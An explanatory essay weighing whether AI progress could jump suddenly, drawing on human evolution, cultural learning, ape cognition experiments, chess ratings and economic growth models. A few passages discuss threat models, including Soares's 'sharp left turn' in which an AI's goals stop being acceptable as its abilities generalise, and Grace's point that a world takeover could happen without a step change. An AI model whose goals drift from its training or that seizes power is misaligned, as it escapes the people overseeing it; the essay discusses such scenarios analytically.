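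Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs better products every year but has forgotten to set up a sales department. On the day it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions, though the products haven't changed. A company that cared about profit would have set up the department earlier.

Christiano thinks evolution left this opportunity unused because natural selection cannot look ahead to what will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even if their group gains a lot.

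AI Impacts infers from the same argument that someone who had selected for human-like success from the start could have produced human-like but somewhat less capable creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains. *Homo floresiensis*, a small relative of ours that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, may have been close to this. Its brain was about as big as a chimpanzee's, and archaeologists found stone tools near its bones.

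Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's reply overlooks how general human ability turned out to be. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which none of our distant ancestors practised. Evolution shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also learn these sciences. If selection for a few narrow tasks could produce such general ability by accident, AI developers might also stumble on it. He grants that developers, unlike evolution, are aiming for generality, so the curve of AI progress should look at least somewhat different.

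This is a gap in Christiano's account, which explains why chimpanzees are bad at technology but not why human abilities went so far beyond what natural selection had favoured. But people with modern brains lived for perhaps ten thousand generations before anyone built a nuclear reactor, so much of that extra ability came from cumulative culture.

Alexander came to think the analogy deserved little weight. Christiano and Yudkowsky later found a forecast they disagreed on. Yudkowsky gave AI a somewhat better chance of soon winning the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, earlier than Christiano had thought likely. That counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, but the bet was about speed, and fast progress can still be gradual.

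### Ngo's doubts

Ngo, an AI researcher, split Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave a 50 percent probability to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gave 30 percent to the second, that people will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is only 15 percent. A reader asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that he was rebutting a rebuttal of one argument for the original claim, and that arguments so far removed from the question should not change anyone's view much.

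His doubt about animals rests on why other species have so little culture. He put a 45 percent probability on the explanation that fits Christiano's argument, that culture would have been useful to them but selection did not directly favour it. He put 40 percent on advanced culture being of little use to an animal until its other abilities are near the human level, and 15 percent on the necessary skills being too complex for such an animal to evolve. If either of the last two explanations is right, progress might have been abrupt even if selection had favoured culture all along.

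Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. On average, the first failure comes at attempt number 1/(1 − *p*), which is the 10th attempt if *p* is 90 percent, the 20th if it is 95 percent and the 100th if it is 99 percent. If a species steadily improved at copying, its skills would last only a little longer at first and then much longer, leaving far more time for somebody to improve them. Ngo credits the idea to experiments by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland.

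One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. People would reliably pass on how to catch a fish long before how to build a house, so the total number of skills might grow smoothly. The arithmetic also gives little reason to expect a jump in AI. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so software passed the threshold for reliable copying decades ago.

Ngo also doubts that people reliably recognise important ideas. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's systems, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that chimpanzees could gain hugely from it. The later researchers take up a neglected idea, the larger its effect could be, because they would have more computing power to apply to it.

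Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that what is selected for matters more than how skillfully the selection is done. He imagined a physics student who, after years of related work, takes up abstract algebra only when a problem in relativity requires it, and learns it quickly. The student's algebra would improve suddenly without a matching leap in their physics. Shah compared culture in human evolution to the algebra, whereas AI developers pursue usefulness throughout. He argued that even developers as short-sighted as evolution would see usefulness rise gradually if they always selected for it.

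Shah's argument is persuasive for abilities that developers measure. But developers often train a system on something easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of a text, and found that it could also translate and do simple arithmetic. An ability that arrives this way could leap as the student's algebra did, and some such abilities might matter a great deal.

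### Henrich and the start-up problem

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, people are born with special skills for learning from one another, and most of an adult's advantage over an ape comes from years of using those skills. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, holds a strong version of this view. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he attributes human brilliance to the sharing of information in communities and across generations.

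Patel, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, mentions European explorers who starved in places where foragers had thrived for thousands of years. Robert Burke and William Wills died this way in central Australia in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Aboriginal people also ate, but probably did not prepare it properly. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the local people and lacked only the knowledge of how to prepare the fern. Cassava is even harder to prepare, and Patel wonders how anyone discovered by trial and error the ten steps that keep it from causing cyanide poisoning.

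In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich uses a start-up problem to explain why only humans have so much culture when it is so useful. A big brain uses a lot of energy, and an animal that has to discover everything for itself soon gains little from a bigger one. A large stock of know-how about cooking, hunting and tools would make a bigger brain worth the energy, but a species needs big brains to build up that stock, so most species never start accumulating it.

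Henrich suggests that our ancestors escaped the trap when they began to live on the ground. Their hands were free for tools, and they could find tools that others had left behind. Predators drove them into larger groups, where the young had more people to copy. In such groups, some males did better by forming lasting pairs than by fighting every rival. Children then had more known relatives to learn from and to help feed them through a long childhood. Once know-how began to build up, evolution favoured better learners, who added to it. Henrich presents this history as speculative.

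Parts of it are testable. In a related theory, Michael Muthukrishna and his colleagues argued that larger brains let animals learn more useful behaviour, so more of them survive and form larger groups, which offer more to learn. According to a letter in Inference, the theory's predictions fit primate data well. But rival theories also predict a link between brain size and group size. Herrmann and colleagues note that the same correlation supports the idea that primate brains grew to cope with allies and competitors.

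*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two species living in similar zoo conditions. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. One possible explanation is that selection for learning from others also makes animals better at solving problems alone. Two species are a small sample, and they differ in more than sociability. But if the explanation is right, culture and general intelligence may have grown together in humans, and it may be a mistake to ask which one caused our success.

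### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues tested the cultural hypothesis. If humans just have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes at everything. If humans instead have special skills for learning from others, children with no schooling should do about as well as apes on tasks involving objects and much better on social tasks.

The team gave the same 16 tasks to chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, orangutans in Indonesia, and children in a German city. The chimpanzees were 10 years old on average and the children two and a half. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, such as tracking a hidden reward as its container moved. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching a demonstration. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

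| Group | Number tested | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 105 | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | about 68% | about 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | about 59% | about 33–36% |

The tie on physical tasks was not a tie on each one. Chimpanzees were better at using a stick to reach a reward and at adding quantities together, whereas children were better at judging causes before they acted. On the social side, children were ahead in five of the six tasks. (The percentages have little meaning in themselves, because participants could get some tasks right a third or half of the time by guessing.)

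This is good evidence that toddlers do not outperform chimpanzees in every area, but it is weaker evidence about adults. The children still had most of their development ahead of them, so a general advantage could appear later. The social tasks also favoured the children, because the apes always had to read the gestures of a human experimenter, usually through a mesh or a plastic window, while each child had a parent in the room.

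Later studies raise further doubt about what the physical tests measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes even though a macaque's brain is roughly a sixth the size of a chimpanzee's. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, a more recent study, reported a similar result for ravens, whose brains weigh about as much as a few coins. If animals with such different brains score so similarly, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers does not rule out a large difference in general ability.

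### A mistaken claim about memory

Many people have gone further and concluded from a 2007 study by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. Working memory is the basic mental skill of holding information in mind while using it. In the study, numerals flashed briefly on a screen, and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu then touched the places where they had been, in the right order. He did better than the university students who were tested.

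Collins, who had once repeated the claim himself, explains in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (2024) why it was wrong. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson pointed out in *Science* in 2010 that Ayumu had practised extensively and the students had not practised at all. They then trained two students, who did better than Ayumu had. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns had already found in 2009 that people who practised could match him. A 2022 review by Dwight Read and colleagues estimated that chimpanzees can hold two items in working memory, give or take one, well below the figure for human adults.

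The correction weakens the idea that some animals have minds as good as ours and lack only our culture. Working memory could matter a lot for reasoning. To see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, a person has to keep four things and two relations in mind, which would be difficult with a working memory that held only two items.

### Relations between relations

The main rival explanation centres on comparisons of this kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that only humans can reason systematically about relations between relations. Preschool children understand the comparison between the nest and the doghouse, although the objects look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues think this ability underlies human language, culture and reasoning about causes. If they are right, language and culture alone could not explain the gap between humans and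 other animals.

Many animals, including apes, baboons and pigeons, have passed versions of a test meant to measure this ability. When the experimenter shows two identical shapes, AA, the animal has to choose BB over CD. When the shapes are different, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal can pass without any idea of "same" or "different", just by choosing the pair that looks about as varied as the one it was shown.

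An experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues in 2001 fits that explanation. Two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. The variety in a display, measured as entropy, is 0 bits for 16 identical icons and log₂ 16 = 4 bits for 16 different ones. When the researchers cut the displays to two icons, identical pairs still had 0 bits, but different pairs had only log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is much harder to tell from 0. The change barely affected the people's performance. The baboons did as well as before with identical pairs but fell to chance with different ones.

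Two baboons are a very small sample, and a simpler explanation for an animal's success does not prove that it lacks the richer ability. Still, some evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that culture alone does not explain why humans outran chimpanzees. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg brought a young chimpanzee, Gua, into his home and raised her alongside his baby son for nine months. She never learned to talk, and no later chimpanzee has acquired anything like a child's language, even with signs or symbols in place of speech. By contrast, deaf children in Nicaragua created their own sign language after new schools brought them together from the late 1970s, though no adult had one to teach them.

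Chimpanzees that live among people cannot absorb most of human culture, while children can create some of it for themselves, so something in the brain must have changed first. Most of the resulting power came later, as knowledge built up. This is compatible with both Henrich's account and that of Penn and colleagues.

Both accounts still involve a jump, because each includes a threshold that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. AI may have a similar threshold ahead of it, but if the crucial step was reasoning about relations, AI systems may have taken much of that step already. Holyoak, with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu, reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem. Other researchers soon found that it did much worse on unfamiliar versions of these problems, so its ability was less general than a person's.

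### Does AI have such a threshold ahead?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, took up Henrich's account in November 2021, during the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. He called the accumulation of culture a zero-to-one discontinuity. A species can go for ages without any, but its abilities explode soon after it begins to accumulate a little. Accumulating slightly faster after that brings no second explosion. He argued that an AI slightly better than people at accumulating culture would join the human economy, like a brilliant professor or a worker whom employers could copy, rather than found a separate civilisation, as humans did among the animals. Vinding had drawn a similar conclusion the year before.

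A reader replied that the limits on how fast people accumulate knowledge are mostly biological. People sleep, age, lose mental flexibility and die, and they must divide knowledge among specialists because nobody lives long enough to learn everything. An AI need not have any of these limits and might do within one mind what humans need a civilisation to do. The reader also imagined Yudkowsky saying that an AI able to found a civilisation like that of *Homo erectus*, an early human species, would come about twelve days before one able to found a civilisation like ours. Yudkowsky approved of the imitation and said he had briefly tried to remember where he had written it.

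Barnett's conclusion depends heavily on the word "slightly". Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. If an AI learned surgery once, its owner could run 100,000 copies of it the same day. Copying would only refine the process, since people already pass on surgical skill, but it could make it enormously faster. The argument from firsts gives a reason to doubt that AI will start a new kind of accumulation, but it does not limit how fast the existing kind could go.

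In 2022, Nate Soares gave the feared jump its best-known name, the "sharp left turn". He was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares expected that some AI would eventually apply its abilities far outside its training and master fields such as physics and bioengineering without practising their hardest tasks. He noted that humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He also feared that whatever had kept the system's goals acceptable during training would fail at the same time.

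Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, replied that the human jump had a specific cause, which AI development lacks. Humans found a way to pass on some of what they learned, whereas in most species nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes reliably reach later generations. Pope assumes that a brain makes at least two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. If culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what people learn, that is still more than 100,000 updates a generation, compared with one step of genetic evolution.

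Pope's arithmetic treats all updates as equally valuable, which makes the change look too abrupt. Early humans made much the same stone handaxes for over a million years. If culture had advanced 100,000 times as fast as genes from the start, the tools should have changed sooner. Either very little knowledge survived at first, or most of what survived added nothing new. But his main point does not depend on the exact figure, because culture would eventually have outpaced genetic change even if a much smaller share of knowledge had survived.

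AI developers waste far less than evolution did. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas evolution produced countless short-lived learners. They also train it on human writing, which gives it access to human culture from the start. Developers usually begin each new model from scratch, but each uses much more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). Even perfect reuse of that work would therefore give only a modest boost.

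Researchers have tried AI training that resembles evolution more closely, in which an outer process adjusts how an inner one learns. Pope cites a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner learning as on the outer. A later study removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance. In human evolution, the ratio of inner to outer was in the billions, and Pope sees no sign that a sensible developer would recreate it.

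Pope describes two ways a fast takeoff could still happen. AI could speed up AI research, or it could seek out new data that gives it useful abilities, for example by running its own biology experiments. He expects either to bring a smaller relative jump than culture did and to leave people more chance to experiment along the way. AI has already begun to speed up AI research, since it now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

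In January 2025 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, challenged the idea that AI's inheritance of human culture settles whether it could make a similar leap. Humans had no older civilisation to learn from. They invented language, farming and science by coming up with ideas and keeping the ones that made sense. An AI that could do this by itself could keep improving long after it had absorbed everything people know. This is close to Pope's second route, but Byrnes gives it much more weight. He treats learning from human text as a different ability from open-ended discovery, so steady progress in learning from text would be of little help in predicting when AI might become capable of such discovery.

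Patel identified another possible threshold in June 2025. Language models at that time did not learn on the job as human employees do, and most of what one copy worked out for a user never reached the other copies. He argued that if developers solved that problem, copies doing every kind of job could pool what they learned, and the combined system might soon be superintelligent even without a better algorithm. By Pope's own reasoning, this deserves attention because much of what many learners worked out was again being lost. The loss is probably much smaller than it was in evolution, since most conversations with a model teach it little new, and developers already train later models on some of them.

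## Vinding's argument that the leap cannot be repeated (from 2020)

Whether AI has a great threshold ahead of it depends partly on whether any are left. In his essay of June 2020, Vinding argued that the steps that set humans apart were of a kind that cannot recur. He starts with three differences between individuals. Compared with chimpanzees, people can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate closely within their own groups. (He also repeats the mistaken claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, but nothing else in the essay depends on it.)

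These differences led to two abilities that chimpanzees lack altogether, symbolic language and cumulative technology, and each strengthened the other. Language let people pass on technical knowledge and add to it, and the books, telescopes and particle accelerators they built helped them learn more about the world.

Vinding calls both changes zero-to-one differences. His examples are planetary motion and evolution, where he thinks later scientists can only refine what is known. He qualifies his claims, writing that the leap cannot be repeated "in many respects" and that later improvements to our theories will "likely" be less significant.

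He also points out that both abilities grew slowly, through exchanges among many brains and the tools they designed. Anyone who credits the whole gap to better individual brains will therefore expect too much from improving the design of a single machine. He concludes that a sudden local takeoff is unlikely, and that people who focus on that scenario may neglect cultural and institutional change. He adds that his points are "by no means a case for complacency about risks from AI".

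### Two arguments in one essay

Vinding argues separately that the leap was a first and so cannot happen again, and that it was slow and involved many people. His conclusion about takeoff depends mainly on the second argument. If great ability comes from exchanges among many minds and tools, one cleverly designed machine should not far surpass everyone else, even if many great firsts are still to come.

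Conversely, even if no great firsts remain, refinements could put one group far ahead. At the Battle of Omdurman in 1898, both armies had rifles and artillery, but the British-led army had newer weapons, including machine guns. The British-led side lost about 50 men and killed more than 10,000. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, wrote that a takeover of the world could happen without a step change in anything, though she thought a takeover was less likely without one.

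### What "cannot be repeated" could mean

The claim that the leap cannot be repeated has at least three readings:

1. No first can happen twice.
2. Once a field has had its great first, nothing as large remains in that field.
3. No first as large as language or cumulative technology remains anywhere.

That no first can happen twice is true by definition. It applies equally to the first roller coaster, and it tells a forecaster nothing.

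The claim that no gain as large remains is plainly right in some fields. Astronomers know the positions of the nearest planets to within about a kilometre, so better measurements can remove only about a kilometre of error. But the next jump can come in another field. Planetary astronomy was already very accurate by 1850, before anyone had published the theory of natural selection, shown that germs cause disease or discovered the electron.

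The argument would limit future jumps only if no equally large first remained anywhere. Even then, it would limit only firsts, and a forecaster would still need a reason to think that refinements could not add up to as much.

The essay gives little support for this broadest claim. The evolution example shows only that a discovery cannot happen twice, and the planetary one only that a single field can be nearly finished. Vinding comes closest to supporting it when he writes that our theories "work decently at explaining most of the phenomena around us". But how well they work depends on which phenomena people have noticed. Before the microscope, nobody knew there were bacteria to explain. Physicists now attribute about 95 percent of the energy in the universe to dark matter and dark energy, and do not know what either is. One could object that neither affects daily life, but someone could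 have said the same of radioactivity before 1896.

Vinding could defend the broad claim better by pointing to how general the two human abilities are. The theory of natural selection transformed biology, but language helped people make discoveries in every field. There may be very few steps that general, and perhaps humans have already taken them all. This argument is close to Deutsch's claim that people can already create any possible explanation, and it has the same weakness, since nobody has a complete list of such steps.

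### A sum of small steps

Vinding himself describes the leap as many small steps. He compares "the entire collection of models and theories that we currently have" with "further improvements". If he means that no single improvement will match the entire collection, he is right, but no single step in the past matched it either. If he means all future improvements together, he is predicting that everything people and machines have yet to learn matters less than what people have learned so far, and the essay doesn't show that.

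His energy example can be checked with numbers. Common estimates put today's use at about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year. Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun directly above the atmosphere. The Earth blocks a disc of about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so it receives some 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts. Over the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that comes to 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules, or roughly 9,000 times what people use. (Clouds, air and ground reflect about 30 percent of it back into space.)

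| Energy per year | Joules | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Food of five million people before farming | about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | |
| World energy use in 1800, mostly firewood | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1,300 times |
| World energy use today | about 6 × 10²⁰ | 30 times |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | about 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 9,000 times |

The first row uses a rough guess at the world's population before farming. People have always used energy by eating, so Vinding's comparison no longer starts from zero once food is included. Total use has risen about 40,000-fold on this measure, mostly because population grew more than 1,600-fold. Each person today uses only about 25 times as much energy as a human body gets from food. The next 9,000-fold increase would be smaller as a ratio than the whole rise so far, but thousands of times larger in joules.

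Someone in 1800 could have made Vinding's argument just as well, by saying that people had gone from harvesting no energy to harvesting 20 quintillion joules a year and that this could never happen again. Since then, the annual harvest has grown by about 29 times that amount.

Vinding calls such increases "merely quantitative differences", but a large enough increase can bring a new ability. Germany's V-2 rocket of the 1940s reached about 1.6 kilometres per second and fell back to Earth. At about five times that speed, or 7.8 kilometres per second, a rocket moving sideways above the air stays in orbit. Engineers reached that speed in 1957 and launched the first artificial satellite.

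Growth can be slow even when there is plenty of room for it. If energy use rose by 2.3 percent a year, it would take about 400 years to equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Vinding does not expect the future to be small. In 2022 he calculated that if the economy grew by 3 percent a year for 200 years, it would then add more than eleven times today's world economy in a single year. His disagreement with people who expect a fast takeoff is mostly about how soon such growth could come.

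### Whether anyone could have named a first in advance

Even if great firsts remain, people may not be able to name them, because in the past this has depended on the kind of first. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines about 400 years before anyone flew an aeroplane. In 1802 the theologian William Paley described the problem that natural selection later solved, why living things look designed, but he thought the answer was God. Before their discovery, nobody had asked a question to which X-rays were the answer. No creature could have described language before language existed.

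So a list of possible firsts written today would probably include an explanation of consciousness, for example, but leave out anything that people lack the concepts to describe. A short list would be weak evidence that few great firsts remain. It would not be evidence that many remain, since anyone can claim that the future holds things nobody can imagine. Vinding also offers a partial answer, taken from Hanson and Naam: people can already reason in general terms about minds and machines that do not yet exist, which a creature without language could not do.

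### Copying minds and automating research

One candidate for a zero-to-one step has already happened. Anyone with the right files can copy a trained AI system along with everything it has learned. Nobody could duplicate a mind before, so copying can be described as going from zero to one, even though it only refines how skill is passed on.

AI Impacts considers whether copying could cause a discontinuity, since the first AGI might soon become a huge number of AGIs. It answers that nearly every product takes much more work to make the first time than to make again. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of people can install it, but they already have one that is only slightly worse. Copying therefore enlarges a jump caused by something else, but does not cause one itself.

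Experience with language models supports this. People could copy the models of 2019 as perfectly as today's, but those models could barely write a coherent page, so even a million copies would have been of little use. Perfect copying is a first that people reached long after language and science, and nearly all of its effect came later, as developers improved the models.

Research without humans is another candidate for a second leap. So far, people have had some part in every scientific discovery, if only by choosing the question. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024), Vinding argues that automating research would be less of a break from the past than it sounds, because engineers already use the best available tools to build better ones. He quotes Naam's example of Intel, whose engineers designed each new chip on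 computers running on earlier chips. That feedback loop made Intel's products much better, but the company's growth slowed as it became larger.

He adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly began to improve software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. Such an increase might come soon. According to the forum post *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, human research capacity grows by about 5 percent a year, while the number of AI researchers that people could run has been growing 25-fold a year. At that rate, the number would grow a millionfold in a little over four years.

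To see how much such bottlenecks would limit progress, suppose a team spends nine-tenths of a project thinking and one-tenth building and testing. If machines made the thinking instant, the building and testing would still take a tenth of the original time, so progress could be at most ten times as fast. Vinding is right that a million times as many agents would not bring a million times the progress. But at ten times the speed, a century of ordinary progress would take ten years, an enormous capability jump. The limit would also rise if machines did the building faster, and it hardly applies to fields such as mathematics that need few experiments.

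Automated research could also remain narrow. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common inference that superintelligence in every field would arrive soon after AI systems took over AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. This is a problem for a system that improves itself, because it needs some way to tell whether a change was an improvement. It can check within seconds whether a program runs faster, but it may have to wait years to learn whether a new policy worked.

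A related idea is that AI systems would be the first minds to redesign themselves. Human brains do most of the world's thinking, but people have hardly changed how those brains work. AI Impacts grants that AI improving itself could create a feedback loop, but replies that such loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. It therefore asks for a specific reason to expect this one to be an exception. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, similarly argues that leading defences of rapid self-improvement rest on assumptions about growth that lack enough support. These replies put the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion. They don't show that the loop would be weak, and nobody has yet observed one running without people.

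### Whether AGI would start high

A new kind of achievement matters most to a forecaster if it starts at a high level. AI Impacts calls this "starting high" and lists three reasons to expect it of AGI. First, AGI would be an especially new kind of thing, so it could start progress on measures that had always been at zero. Second, a mature AGI would have a huge effect, so perhaps even the simplest working version would too. Third, a poor but working AGI may not be possible, much as half a word processor is of no use to a writer.

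AI Impacts replies that such a leap would also show up on older, broader measures. It also knows of no general tendency for technologies that matter greatly when mature to arrive with larger jumps. If an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person, then people are an example of a lesser general intelligence that works, which counts against the idea that general intelligence has to be excellent or absent. AI Impacts says it would take the argument more seriously if somebody found a technology that started high on an important measure without affecting any broader one, or if history showed that valuable technologies tended to start high.

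In an online debate, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, defended a version of starting high. He argued that every invention brings a jump in proportion to its importance, so the first AGI would bring a larger jump than the first word processor did. He thought of general intelligence as a discrete ability to reason about messy physical surroundings, and expected a leap when machines first acquired it, even if the underlying technology had improved smoothly.

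Carl Shulman, another participant, had objected that this needs a "separate, additional miracle", because a brilliant new algorithm with no weaker predecessors would have to appear just as AI was beginning to speed up its own development. He also noted that AI had passed human ability in one field after another over decades, which suggested a smoother path than the one humans took. Bensinger accepted that this was some evidence against his view.

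Much of the dispute depends on which systems count as doing any general reasoning at all. A reader asked Bensinger whether GPT-3 already reasoned about the physical world a little when it wrote about physical events, or whether Tesla's driver-assistance system did so when it steered a car. The reader thought such systems reasoned poorly but "definitely 'at all'". Bensinger did not count the car, and he could see a case for GPT-3 but doubted it. If these systems count, general reasoning started at a low level and developers have been improving it since. If they don't, the first machine that does count may look like a leap mainly because of where someone drew the line. The evidence since then supports Shulman's view, because language models became useful for a wide range of tasks over several generations, and the early ones were general but performed poorly.

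### Chess ratings and perfect play

Vinding also uses chess to challenge the idea that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence, far below what machines could reach. He gives ratings on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength: about 300 for an early beginner, 800 for a novice, 2,000 to 2,199 for an expert and 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, the highest any human has reached. He cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3,600. If so, Carlsen's best rating is more than 2,500 points above an early beginner's and only about 700 below perfect play.

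The history of computer chess also suggests that the range of human ability is wide. Computers could beat a novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997. By then, Vinding writes, they had a million times as much computing power.

But a beginner and a champion differ mostly in what they have learned. Carlsen was once a beginner, with much the same brain design as he has now. The wide range therefore supports Vinding's view that learning matters a great deal, but it has little bearing on the scale in Yudkowsky's argument, which is about different kinds of brain.

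The small gap at the top has another explanation. If two players' ratings differ by D points, the weaker one should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 718 points, from 2,882 to 3,600, gives 0.016, or about one draw and 31 losses in every 32 games. Elo ratings therefore measure how often players win and draw against one another. They do not measure how much better one player understands the game.

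Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, a player who makes no losing mistakes can draw even against a perfect opponent. Suppose an engine loses 2 games in 100 to a perfect player and draws the other 98. It scores 0.49, which puts it only 7 rating points behind, and even a perfect understanding of the game could add no more than that in this match. In a game without draws, a perfect player who won every time would have no finite rating.

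The estimated rating of perfect play depends heavily on how often people could draw against it. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, gave the example of a player rated 2,800 who draws one game in fifty against a perfect player. That player averages 0.01 points per game, so the perfect player's rating cannot exceed about 3,600. With one draw in 500 the limit would be about 4,000, and with one in 5,000 about 4,400. The true figure is unknown because there is no perfect player to test.

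Regan also estimated the rating of perfect play from players' mistakes. He compared their moves with those of a strong engine, Rybka 3, and found that the average error shrank steadily as ratings rose from 2,200 to 2,700. Extending the line to zero error gave 3,571. But that is almost 900 points beyond the data, and zero error means only that Rybka, which later engines beat easily, found nothing to correct. In the forum thread *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, Regan wrote that two common indicators "give wildly different answers", and that his own method combines them into something reasonable.

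Rating lists already put the best chess programs above 3,600, but these ratings come from games between programs and only loosely match human ratings. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses co-founder Frederic Friedel's estimate of roughly 4,000. According to a chatbot's summary quoted in the article, he reasoned that a machine that almost never loses to people would not gain another 1,000 points from 1,000 times as much computing power.

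If Vinding had used Go instead of chess, the best human would have looked much further from the top. Go, as usually played in tournaments, has no draws. DeepMind rated the version of its program AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 at 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero, announced the next year, at 5,185. Games between similar programs can exaggerate such gaps, but AlphaGo Zero also beat the earlier version by 100 games to 0. Vinding does warn that chess is a limited game. Its fixed rules and frequent draws make it an especially poor guide to how much room remains in science, where a better theory can keep producing new results.

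### Two meanings of intelligence and two models of growth

In 2022 Vinding restated the disagreement without relying on firsts. He distinguished two meanings of intelligence: the cognitive abilities of an individual person or machine, and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. He argued that people disagree about how much of the ability to achieve goals comes from individual minds.

He describes two simplified models. In Model 1, human thinking is by far the main bottleneck to economic and technological growth, so once AI surpasses people in enough areas, the economy could double in months or weeks. (An economy that doubled every two months would be 64 times as large after a year.) In Model 2, thinking is one bottleneck among many, and machines gradually take over more of the work while growth continues at roughly familiar rates. Vinding finds Model 2 more plausible but says it also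 involves serious risks, such as bad institutions becoming permanent.

His main evidence is that growth has slowed while machines have become more capable. Computers have far surpassed people at arithmetic and memory since about 1950, but the world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by only about 3 percent in the 2010s. The economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and by his reading of the historical estimates, three doublings had always brought faster growth before. He considers each such trend weak evidence on its own but finds them fairly compelling together.

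Some readers questioned the two meanings of intelligence. One pointed out that Yudkowsky defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many areas, which is the second meaning. Another answered that Yudkowsky also fears a superintelligence that starts with very little influence over the world, which makes sense only if intelligence is something inside the machine. Vinding replied that supporters of Model 1 see little distance between the two meanings, and that he was not accusing anyone of using the wrong definition.

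The most important reply accepted nearly all of Model 2 and still predicted explosive growth. Even if thinking is only one bottleneck among many and machines surpass people gradually, a richer economy can build more AI systems, which produce more ideas, which make the economy richer. For most of history, people played the role of AI in this loop, because more food supported more people, who had more ideas. On this view, growth slowed after the 1960s because richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth fell from about 2 percent a year in the 1960s to about 1.2 percent in the 2010s, which could directly account for perhaps two-fifths of the slowdown. The AI loop would not depend on birth rates, because a company that earns more can buy more AI.

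Vinding called this the most plausible way growth could explode, but doubted that factories could produce the hardware fast enough. The number of robots in use, for example, was growing by about 12 percent a year. He noted that at that rate, in 20 years people would make more robots in one year than in all of history up to 2020, but the economy would still not double every year.

The reader answered that present growth in robots is a poor guide to future growth, because most robots can still do only a few jobs. Suppose an old technology improves by 5 percent a year, and a new one starts a tenth as good but improves by 20 percent a year. The new one takes about 17 years to catch up. Few people buy it before then and nearly everyone does afterwards, so its early sales would not predict the switch. Vinding replied that machines overtake people one task at a time, so the change should be spread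 over many years. Both could be right about different jobs. A robot that can lift boxes but not open doors may be useful in a factory and almost useless in a house, so one more skill could create a large market at once.

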